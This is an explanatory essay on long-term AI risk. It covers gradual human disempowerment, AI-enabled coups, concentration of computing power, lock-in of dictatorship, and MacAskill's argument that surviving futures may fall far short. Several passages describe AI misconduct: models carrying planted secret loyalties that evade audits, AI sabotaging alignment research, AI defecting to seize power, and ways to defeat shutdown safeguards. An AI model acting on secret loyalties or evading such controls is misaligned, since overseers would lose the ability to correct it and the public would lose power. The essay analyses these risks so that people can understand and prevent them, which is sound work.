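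Even if no advanced AI survived, people would probably build it again. Rodriguez doubts that survivors would give up technology for good, because every group would have to keep refusing it for centuries. Recovery would therefore probably expose humanity to the dangers of AI a second time. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* raises the question of whether building safe AI once would be strong evidence that a later society could do it again. It would be strong evidence if safety depended mainly on the technology, but much weaker if the first builders had been unusually careful or lucky. Survivors of an AI disaster might be more cautious, though OscarD and MacAskill both expect this effect to be small.

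David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, replied to OscarD that even a temporary decline in values could become permanent if people built powerful AI during it and the AI preserved the worse values. This could happen if, for example, a society got its data centres running again within ten years but took a century to regain its openness and trust.

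## Could people lose control of their future without a disaster?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their say over the future without a war, a pandemic or an AI rebellion. Companies, governments and individuals would keep choosing AI over people, one job and one decision at a time, because it was better or cheaper. Each choice might be sensible, but together they could lead to a world where what people want no longer affects what happens.

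It is hard to say exactly what people would lose, because humanity has no leader and no agreed aims. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control at this scale as humanity's "collective capacity to set and reset goals".

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today, both because people influence them on purpose, by voting, protesting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to function. An employer who wants output has to pay workers, and a government that wants revenue and soldiers has to keep its population reasonably healthy, educated and loyal. People can easily overlook how much this dependence protects them, because every economy and state so far has needed people.

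AI could remove the economy's need for people. People whose work was no longer worth paying for would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what those people want. More and more trade could consist of automated businesses buying chips, power and land from one another. People would also lose their roles as managers and investors if their judgement was slower and worse than AI's. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, predicted in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that investors will stop funding universities because automation will give a better return.

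The damage that harmful ideas do to a society has always limited how far they spread. For example, a movement that persuaded people to stop working or having children would weaken any society that adopted it. An automated society could keep functioning anyway, so such ideas could spread much further. AI systems might also produce most of what people read and watch, and exchange ideas with one another that no human sees.

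Duvenaud argues that liberal democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them power built better armies and more productive economies. That advantage disappears if AI replaces workers and soldiers. Rulers have also had to worry that soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated police force would follow its operators' orders.

This history is too simple, because moral persuasion and revolution also helped spread democracy. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions a more basic premise, that institutions serve people well enough today for people to correct them when they go wrong. If they don't, people's influence would start lower and might decline faster. But AI would also take less from the many people who never had the ability to correct their institutions.

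### How trouble in one system spreads to the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the market, the state and public opinion can each weaken resistance in the others. People therefore may not be able to rely on the state to protect workers from the market, or on public opinion to restrain the state. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Friendlier laws and attitudes then let them replace more people, which brings more profit.

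People could lose control of their future without a disaster in a hypothetical country that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages in 2030 but from taxes on AI profits by 2050.

| | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Share of revenue from AI profits | 10% | 80% |
| Revenue lost if a fifth of workers strike for a year | 12% | 1% |
| Revenue lost if AI companies move a quarter of their business abroad | 2.5% | 20% |

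Between 2030 and 2050, AI companies take over from workers as the group ministers cannot ignore. Schools and hospitals used to pay for themselves in part, because healthy and educated people earned more and paid more tax. By 2050 schools and hospitals bring in no extra tax, and they compete for money with power stations for data centres.

Voters then elect a party that promises to double the tax on AI. The companies warn that they will leave, and the finance ministry's own AI system correctly forecasts that revenue would fall, along with the basic income that most voters live on. The party settles for a token increase. Many voters accept this, partly because they get their news from assistants that the same companies run. Elections continue, and voters keep the right to vote.

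Countries that live on oil are the closest precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that have little incentive to look after their people. It claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia instead shows that a state can give its citizens a good deal of money but very little power. Norway has oil and a healthy democracy, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. This supports the paper's advice to tax AI early, while governments still depend on their citizens.

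Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, raised a good objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* and the discussion below it. If the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another and all start out working fairly well, they might keep one another working well. Rich citizens could fund media they trust and elect governments that protect their wealth. The best answer is that AI reduces the need for people in all three systems at once, so people couldn't rely on any one of them to repair the others. But the argument depends on how strong these effects are, which nobody knows.

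### Why obedient AI might not prevent it, and why it might last

Every AI system in the example does what its operator wants. The ministry's forecasts are honest, and the companies' systems make money as instructed. Making AI obey its operators is therefore not enough. Duvenaud calls the remaining problem the "misalignment of our civilization". He imagines a government that puts a slightly superhuman AI to work while officials argue over whether it should pursue world peace or national interests. The AI gets muddled instructions, which factions compete to rewrite, and ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone else permanently loses influence.

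Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent because people who lost power would also lose the means to regain it. Their strikes would no longer hurt the economy, they could not overthrow a government whose security forces were automated, and they might not agree that anything was wrong. A country that changed course alone could also fall behind its rivals. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar trap, in which institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, until people can no longer contest what the systems decide. Sahoo's argument is speculative, since an institution that valued human judgement could choose to keep paying for it.

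Losing influence could eventually threaten people's lives, because they need land and energy that an AI economy could use for other things. Duvenaud expects people to live in luxury for a long time first, while the machine economy grows around them. Once land or energy became scarce, using an acre to support a few families might seem "criminally decadent", since the same resources could run millions of digital minds. Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long.

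This last step is much weaker than the argument about lost influence. Duvenaud admits that keeping people alive would be very cheap and that their property rights might survive. He calls this "one of the fuzzier parts of this whole story".

### Could people tell their AIs to protect them?

Davidson argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. A few dozen people lead the most important governments and AI companies. If their AIs were truthful and far cleverer than any human adviser, the AIs would warn these leaders in time that they were about to lose power. Because there are so few of them, the leaders should be able to agree on how to prevent it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

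Kulveit replied that much depends on whose wishes an AI follows. A government's AI might serve the state as an institution, in which case officials would end up approving decisions they had no real part in. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship. He also doubts that formal power guarantees real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends the money.

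A commenter answered that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, opponents drove out James II, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrender elsewhere. The commenter thought persuasion also mattered, since some aristocrats read Voltaire and came to agree with him. AI writers might likewise persuade people to hand over power. But people who wanted to keep power could use their own AI writers, and might need only a small share of total resources to produce equally engaging work.

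Davidson also asked why officials wouldn't notice that a government AI was sidelining them and change its goals. Another of the paper's authors suggested that they might notice and accept it. A leader might take a deal that offered a hundred years of wealth and power and let the AI do as it pleased afterward. If some leaders took such deals, others would have to do the same or lose their position sooner.

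Davidson then tried to build the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Their AIs do not seek power, but they spend more than 99% of the value they create on things that no human would consider worthwhile and give their owners the rest. The owners use them anyway, because even this small share gives them an advantage over other people. The owners gradually persuade themselves that the AIs' projects matter, and they prefer assistants that don't contradict them.

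He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Cultures often change because older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for decades. Millions of AI researchers working at more than a hundred times human speed should be able to fix that, unless they were so badly misaligned that they sabotaged the work. Such sabotage would be a more familiar kind of AI risk.

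Kulveit's reply shows that AI can be obedient without protecting the public, but not that everyone would lose power. If AI reliably obeys somebody, it is more likely that a few people would keep their influence while most would be disempowered.

### Could other income replace wages?

Davidson points out that if AIs earn no wages, the income they generate goes to the people who own them. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. He accepts that this would leave wealth very concentrated, because most people own little.

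Ownership also did not protect every earlier elite. Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections when industry arrived but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Because that wealth went to other people, the example is better evidence that ownership can shift between humans than that humans could lose it to AI.

Wages also protect people in a way other income does not. A reply on Kulveit's behalf explained that someone who loses their savings but can still work need not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might. If nobody could earn a living, everyone would depend on the state to enforce their property rights or send them money. The same reply noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, even if they had AI advisers. A critic pointed out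 that such rules would restrict AI investors at least as much, so the rules would benefit well-connected people rather than machines.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares giving everyone capital with taxing capital to fund a basic income. Both can produce the same distribution of income after tax, but the basic income has to rise in line with total capital income. Capital owners would have a reason to lobby for slower increases.

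Even a small difference in growth rates would matter a great deal. Suppose a basic income starts at 20% of capital income and grows by 5% a year, while capital income grows by 10%. After thirty years, payments would have more than quadrupled, but their share of capital income would have fallen to about 5%. People would feel richer every year even as the gap between their income and the owners' widened. Davidson suggests that the state give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. To undo this, owners would have to take away people's property, which is harder than blocking an annual increase.

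The choice of tax also matters. In the redistribution model, a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, eventually raises almost nothing because the income goes to scarce hardware or human inputs instead. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) considers a country whose AI belongs to a foreign company. Local businesses pay the company a tax-deductible licence fee, and the company reinvests its profits until it owns much of the country's capital. Ordinary corporate tax collects almost none of this money. A levy on AI revenue raises the most, while a withholding tax on the licence fees, combined with a rebate, limits foreign ownership the most.

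*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) finds that governments could fund large transfers without coming close to nationalising AI, and that countries better at collecting AI profits could fund them with less advanced AI. Keeping the payments going once recipients have little to bargain with is harder. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, argues that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, but the disagreement is about whether votes would still have much effect.

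Duvenaud worries that politics would become a fight over shares of a fixed total of basic income, which would give each group a reason to silence the others. He concedes that this is not inevitable, because the groups could instead campaign together for a larger total.

### Would people notice and object?

Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological case against the theory in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but ignore feedback that could slow or reverse the process, as when people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He cites the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811–12, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, film and television writers in the United States went on strike and demanded limits on AI. Jedlička thinks displaced professionals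 may organise better than earlier workers did.

He also expects different countries to take different approaches. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over how companies use AI. If one country kept people in important roles and did well, others could copy it, which would make a single worldwide decline less likely.

Jedlička is right that the process would probably not be smooth, but resistance can fail, as it did when the Luddites tried to stop the factories. In Duvenaud's account, protest makes things worse. If 30 or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to block roads, governments would feel they had to restrict protest, and would no longer need those people to be free to go to work. Strikes also work best while employers still need the strikers. People would therefore have the most power to resist early on,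 when AI might be making their lives better and the danger would be hardest to see.

Davidson is more hopeful about timing. He concludes that much of the work can wait because a gradual process gives people years to study the problem with help from increasingly capable AI, whereas a sudden takeover might give them no second chance. Waiting is reasonable for detailed remedies but risky for any protection that people must win while they still have bargaining power.

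### Can anyone measure it?

There is little direct evidence so far. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where the AI might distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In other cases, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. Some later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

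Moderate and severe cases became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kinds of people giving ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average. This is worrying because a company that trained its AI to please users might make the problem worse, and customers would not complain. But the study measured individual conversations, not influence over institutions, and a government could ignore its citizens even if they all used AI wisely.

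*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a score for human influence over culture:

score = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

The four parts measure how much popular culture people make, how much they decide what others see, how much they interact with one another instead of with AI, and how varied AI-made and AI-selected culture is. The overall score is a weighted average of the four. With equal weights, a country that scored 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would get 0.5, even though AI made most of its culture and chose nearly all of what people saw. Each country would set its own weights, so a government could choose ones that made it look good. The diversity score is an odd inclusion, since AI could produce very varied culture that nobody asked for.

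In his 2025 interview, Duvenaud said one of his co-authors was helping to create a broader Gradual Disempowerment Index. He expected this to be hard because researchers would have to define what a group wants and work out what would have happened if it had wanted something else. The same difficulty affects other risk research. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) classifies ways of losing control of AI but leaves out human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature".

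### Would it matter if AI governed well?

Krook argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) that people would lose something of great value even if AI systems made every important decision kindly and competently. He imagines AI that acts in humanity's best interests while people slowly lose the skills they now take for granted, until assistants choose their meals and clothes. On this view, running one's own life is part of what makes it good, and comfort cannot make up for losing control of it.

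Davidson thinks handing control to AI could be very good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI could be better in every respect. He compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and suggests that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

Duvenaud answers that people should stay in control so they can make this choice themselves. If the best future belonged mainly to digital minds, people who still had power could decide to create it. Wiblin objects that some things might be valuable whether or not any human thinks so, and that AIs might have experiences and preferences that count too. A future that no human chose could then still be good. Duvenaud accepts that this is possible but considers it a strange corner case.

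His own forecast depends heavily on the answer. He puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, defining doom as the destruction of almost everything he values, whether gradually or through a sudden takeover. If he thought a future full of competing, intelligent and very alien beings was a good one, he would expect much the same events but put the chance of doom at only 5 or 10%.

Even if autonomy has no value in itself, people have a practical reason to keep control. A permanent handover is a bet that the AIs have good values and will keep them, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check. If people delegated decisions but could take them back, they would get much of the benefit and could still correct mistakes. But this ability only helps if people use it well, and a society that kept control and chose badly for centuries could do worse than one that had handed control to wise and kind AIs.

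## Could a small group use AI to hold power permanently?

An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly would still be a disaster for everyone else if the owner wanted to rule them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a few people, such as a head of government or the leaders of an AI company, could use AI to seize control of a country, possibly even an established democracy.

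In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar expects such rule to be bad because people willing to seize power are more likely than most to be cruel or selfish, and even well-meaning rulers have little reason to consider anyone else once nobody can remove them. The Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power, killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. A kinder ruler might still impose one narrow set of values and never hear a serious objection to it.

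She concedes that AI could make everyone richer than today's billionaires, and that rulers who felt completely safe would have less reason to torture dissidents. Someone might also take power reluctantly, to stop a reckless race. But in each case people would keep their comforts only as long as the rulers chose to provide them.

### How a small group could take power

The coups report focuses on three dangers: leaders could replace human supporters with loyal AI, AI could have hidden loyalties, and a few people could have sole access to the strongest systems.

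Dictators have always needed supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Large projects need many people too. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and any of them could have quit or talked. AI that could run ministries and operate weapons would free a leader from this dependence. For example, a government might train its military AI to obey the president instead of the law. If the president then ordered it to stop the legislature from meeting, there might be no officer who could refuse. Armies have good reason to avoid building such systems, but a war or an arms race could rush them into it. A coup might not need many machines, since a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it.

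An AI with a secret loyalty would appear to serve the army or the government while helping somebody else. Hadshar worries that such a system could pass its loyalty on to later models it helps to build, and that armed forces could end up using those models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that outside testers mostly failed to find loyalties that researchers had planted in models, though checks of the training data reliably caught them.

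Sole access matters because companies already use some models before they release them. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, the leading company could pull far ahead of its rivals, and a few people inside it might be the only ones with access to AI with superhuman skill at strategy and hacking. They could use it to break into another country's military systems, while everyone else would have only weaker models to detect the plan.

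Power could also become concentrated without a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) says it is probably more plausible that an existing leader would gradually gather more power, as in most recent cases of democratic decline. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines elections that go to whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Voters would accept this because they were getting rich. It would look like gradual disempowerment from the outside, except that some people would be firmly in charge.

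### Who controls AI now?

By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter.

The companies that develop the most advanced models control less of the AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend almost entirely on the big cloud companies for their chips. A rogue executive at either one would therefore need the cloud companies to cooperate, or at least not to notice what their computing power was being used for.

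This check could weaken quickly. In Epoch AI's deliberately simple illustration, the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's computing power, and their share grows by about a third each year. It reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. An economic crash might not spread power out again, because dominant firms could absorb their struggling rivals, as Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*.

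The market for AI services is even more concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models in their own software. A hidden loyalty in one company's models could therefore reach many institutions at once.

Still, several competing companies are very different from one dictator. The danger would be much greater if someone could command them all, and a government is best placed to do that. In a scenario Hadshar invented, the United States fears losing to China and puts all its AI development under a secret council. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the AI models that advise the council. When the president tries to block a merger that would benefit the company, the models predict economic collapse, and the president gives up.

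### How states already use AI to control people

Bales mentions that AI surveillance can be used to enforce repressive laws and identify protesters. Facial recognition makes both much cheaper, since a state no longer needs to pay people to watch the cameras.

Building these tools can also strengthen the companies that make them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites research finding that facial-recognition firms increased their total software production by almost half after winning government surveillance contracts. The contracts bring in money and data, which help firms improve their products. This makes surveillance more effective, and the firms then export the technology. Autocracies have often held back innovation by tightly controlling society, but here control and innovation support each other. That removes one reason to expect repressive states to fall behind, though it doesn't show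 that they will last.

Democracies can build many of the same tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that the features that help authoritarian rule do not depend neatly on the type of regime. These features include merged large databases, links between civilian administration and military infrastructure, too much reliance on automation, and gaps in oversight. The systems need not be advanced or even accurate to help an authoritarian government. If a faulty system flags an innocent person as a threat, that person can still lose a job or go to prison, and others may keep quiet to avoid the same fate. A future autocrat could therefore inherit most of the necessary tools from a government that never meant to use them that way.

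### What could stop a seizure of power?

The strongest obstacle to a small group holding power permanently is that almost everyone else would lose from it, including most people who are powerful now. Generals, judges, rival executives and foreign governments would have reasons to resist, and many would have capable AI of their own. Hadshar suggests that power might stay spread out by default if AI research does not accelerate enough for one developer to gain a lasting lead. Epoch AI notes that freely downloadable models are not far behind the best ones. If that continues, a small group is unlikely to have a decisive advantage for long.

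Companies can also make their systems harder to misuse. They can train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a power grab, have auditors check models for secret loyalties, and improve security so that one person cannot tamper with a model. Today, a plot would need engineers to remove safeguards or alter training data, and any of them might warn a journalist or a regulator. Better legal protection for whistleblowers would make such warnings more likely. But as AI takes over engineers' work, there will be fewer people who could expose a plot.

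Plotters also have to worry that the AI would betray them, and they would be foolish to give it control of an army if they doubted that it shared their aims. As alignment improves, this fear will deter them less, so progress in preventing AI takeover could make a human coup easier.

Some safeguards against one group seizing power make it easier for another. For example, giving officials more control over AI companies makes a takeover by executives harder, but may make one by officials easier. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that dividing control among several bodies helps only if no single coalition can block every way of restoring lawful rule. Suppose a court can order a supplier to shut down a rogue system, the army can switch to a second supplier, and parliament can cut the power to the data centres. If one cloud company hosts both suppliers and controls the power switch, whoever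 controls that company can defeat all three safeguards.

### Why past dictatorships ended

A small group that used AI to take power might not keep it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that concentrated power does not by itself show that people have been permanently disempowered. Totalitarian states have typically fallen to war, resistance or failed succession, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. The Soviet Union seemed permanent to many observers in 1980, but it had dissolved by the end of 1991.

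**Succession.** The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that how long totalitarian rule lasts depends mainly on succession. A regime needs each new generation of leaders to believe in it. But while freer countries exist, it must let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall dangerously behind, and what the leaders learn may destroy their faith in the system. Caplan concluded that the most dangerous technology would be anything that solved this problem for the regime.

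AI might help a regime keep the same goals over time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill summarises a method from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. A ruler would train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and the army, and store copies in many places. The AGI in use would learn and change, so the regime would periodically reload the original to check that the newer version still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the United States Constitution means.

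The ruler might also live indefinitely, through medicine or as a digital copy. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

AI would not remove every problem of succession. Several rulers could quarrel over what the AGI should enforce while they were still building it. The method also works only if the original system has exactly the right goals and applies them sensibly in situations its makers never imagined. Comparing later versions with the original would reveal only drift, so it would miss a mistake in the original.

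**Revolt.** AI weakens revolt more directly, since automation makes strikes and crowds less of a threat. Surveillance would also make it easier to arrest organisers before a crowd formed. In the longer run, MacAskill thinks, a dictator could design people's preferences so that they sincerely supported the regime, which would make spying on them unnecessary. Most of these people might be digital.

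*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will instead make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. Automation would leave many of their citizens unemployed and resentful, and AI would develop in ways their rulers could neither predict nor control. The lack of control over AI is the more serious problem for a dictator. Resentful citizens are dangerous mainly when they can stop the economy or win over soldiers, and they could do neither in a fully automated state. A half-automated state would be much more vulnerable, because it might have mass unemployment and still need human soldiers.

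**Defection.** Rulers need generals and secret police, who are also the people best able to overthrow them. AI could replace these officials, but *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that the ruler would then depend on AI agents and the companies that supply them. The engineers who maintain the AI could overthrow the ruler, as palace guards once could. If AI learned to maintain itself, the engineers would lose this power and only the AI could defect. Its defection would end the dictatorship but would most likely lead to an AI takeover, without restoring anyone's freedom.

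**Foreign competition** is the pressure that AI is least certain to remove. A dictator in one country would still face other countries with their own armies, spies and AI systems. Bales points out that even after the Cold War, other states and companies remained strong enough to act as checks on the United States. To escape all outside pressure, a regime would need a far greater advantage than any country has ever had.

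MacAskill thinks a decisive advantage is fairly likely if AI progress speeds up further AI progress, because a small lead could then grow quickly. A country that kept growing faster than the rest of the world combined could in theory end up with over 99% of all resources, though Hadshar notes many complications that make this less likely. For example, rivals might steal the technology or attack before the gap became too wide.

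Competition could also end without a single winner. If defence became much easier than attack, several dictatorships could each hold their territory forever. They could also sign treaties enforced by AI systems. Having rival AI powers is therefore a good safeguard against one world dictator but a weaker one against permanent dictatorship, because all the rivals might be dictatorships.

### From temporary to permanent rule

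Losing democracy for a time can be terrible, but it need not ruin the long-run future. Portugal spent more than forty years under dictatorship before the army overthrew it in 1974, and it has been a democracy for most of the time since. What matters for permanence is how the chance of escape changes as the years pass. If r₁ is the chance that a regime falls in its first decade, r₂ the chance that it falls in its second if it survived the first, and so on, then

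P(never falls) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

A regime with a constant 10% chance of falling each decade has a 35% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. Cutting the risk to 1% raises the chance of lasting a thousand years to 37%, but the regime will still fall eventually. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves every decade, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling.

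MacAskill describes this kind of progress as "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty years, then uses those to secure the next forty. It doesn't need the technology for permanent rule when it takes power, as long as it stays in power until it gets it. This makes even a short dictatorship far more dangerous during the AI transition than at other times. A dictatorship that began a few years before AGI might get immortal leaders and incorruptible police, which one that began in 1930 had no prospect of getting.

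The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested its central step, which is that an AI system could keep the same goals while running a state for thousands of years. None has done so for even one year. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, described his own discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. Robin Hanson, an economist, objects in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Even if he is right, a billion years of dictatorship would still destroy most of what humanity could have achieved.

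In 2008, long before today's AI, Caplan estimated on Econlib a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admitted that this was guesswork. He also warned that people who want a world government to protect humanity from other disasters could make this one more likely. A single global AI developer would involve a similar trade-off. With no rival to race against, it could take more time over safety, but whoever controlled it would already have much of what a dictator needs.

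## Would a future without disaster still fall far short of what was possible?

The AI transition could avoid every disaster described so far, including mass death and lasting dictatorship, and leave people with a real say over their future. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the think tank Forethought, argue that even then humanity would probably miss most of the good it could have achieved. If they are right, the third test of success, reaching most of that good, is much harder to pass than the other two.

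### Survival and the value of what survives

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, splits the expected value of the future into two factors:

expected value = chance of survival × value given survival

"Survival" here means avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, so an AI takeover that left everyone alive in a worthless world would not count as survival. MacAskill uses "Flourishing" to mean value given survival, which is how good the future would be on average without such a catastrophe, as a share of the best feasible future.

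His example puts the chance of survival at 80% and value given survival at 10%, both close to his own views. The expected value is then 8% of that of the best feasible future. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible, while leaving the 20% risk alone, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. The remaining 18 points require doing both. On these numbers, low value given survival is a problem 36 times as large as non-survival. Raising value given survival from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the whole risk of catastrophe.

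If S is the chance of survival and V is the value given survival, the ratio is

S × (1 − V) / [(1 − S) × V]

This ratio is greater than 1 whenever S is greater than V. With V at 10%, low value given survival is the larger problem unless the chance of existential catastrophe is above 90%. Christiano estimates a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils the future, which would put S at 54% and the ratio at about 11. The comparison is rough because his 46% includes permanent dystopias, while MacAskill treats preventing concentrated human power as a way to improve value given survival, so including the same dictatorship in both factors would count its harm twice.

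MacAskill thinks it is probably harder to make progress on improving the future than on preventing catastrophe, so improving the future may not be the better problem to work on, even if it is the larger one. He considers this the strongest argument against his position, and claims only that the two problems are roughly equal priorities. But he also points out that a world that narrowly escapes catastrophe is probably badly coordinated, so saving it would be worth less than saving an average surviving world.

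### What it means for a future to be worth 10%

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) rates futures on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. "Best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. Other values are defined by gambles, so a future is worth 0.1 if a guarantee of it is as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. A future worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great", and one worth more than 0.9 is near-best.

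This makes their claim much stronger than the platitude that things could always be better. Anyone who values a happy and peaceful world at less than 0.5 must prefer a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction to a guarantee of that world. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitively obvious.

Forethought tests this idea on an imagined world called "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond, all wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they have many cultures to choose from. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. A liberal who mainly wants people to live as they choose would say this future is at least mostly great. Forethought replies that a mistake could still make it lose most of its potential, without anyone living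 in it ever noticing.

### Moral catastrophes, past and present

History makes it plausible that a society could make moral mistakes without noticing them. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment. Often even the victims did not see that these things were wrong. Today tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year, and Forethought suggests that their suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

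Readers who don't care about chickens can probably think of another catastrophe. Many religious people believe that most of humanity follows the wrong faith. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million deaths from it a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Environmentalists see mass extinction, and socialists see extreme inequality. These people can't all be right, but most of them must conclude that humanity is making an enormous moral mistake that much of the world doesn't recognise.

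The history is weaker evidence about a rich future, because wealth and technology could end some of these wrongs without any change in values. Cheap artificial meat might end factory farming even if nobody thought differently about animals. The argument therefore depends on mistakes that would continue after everyone was rich.

### Mistakes that abundance would not fix

One such mistake is to settle only a small part of the reachable universe. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. If value adds up across lives, an ideal civilisation that never left the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what was possible. The people who missed out would never exist, so they couldn't object.

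A large civilisation could still have the wrong kind of population. In a hypothetical example, one world has 10 billion people with a lifetime welfare of 100 each, and another has a trillion people with 5 each. The second world is better under totalism, which adds up everyone's welfare, but worse under a critical-level view, which counts only how far each life is above or below some positive level, here 10.

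| Way of valuing a population | 10 billion people at 100 | 1 trillion people at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 1 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Critical-level view | 900 billion | −5 trillion |

According to totalism, the larger world is five times as good as the smaller one, but on the critical-level view it is worse than an empty universe. A society that followed one view would make a terrible mistake if the other were correct.

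Digital minds, which could greatly outnumber biological ones, create a similar dilemma. If people own them as they now own software, most minds might live far worse lives than they could have. If digital minds instead get full voting rights, they could soon outvote humans on everything, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.

People would also have to decide what makes a life go well. Today health and money help almost everyone, whether wellbeing consists of pleasant experiences, satisfied desires, or things like knowledge and friendship. An advanced society could pursue each of these separately. It might fill its planets with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss and understand nothing. If experience is all that matters, this would be a great success, and a civilisation of scholars and friends would fall far short of it. But if friendship and understanding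 matter too, filling the planets with these machines would waste much of what was possible.

The first people to settle space might decide how it is divided and used for everyone after them. If whoever arrives first can keep a star system, a few aggressive groups could end up with most of the universe. Equal shares would be fairer, but many people would squander theirs. Some environmentalists would want to leave nearly all of space untouched, which others would regard as wasting almost all of it.

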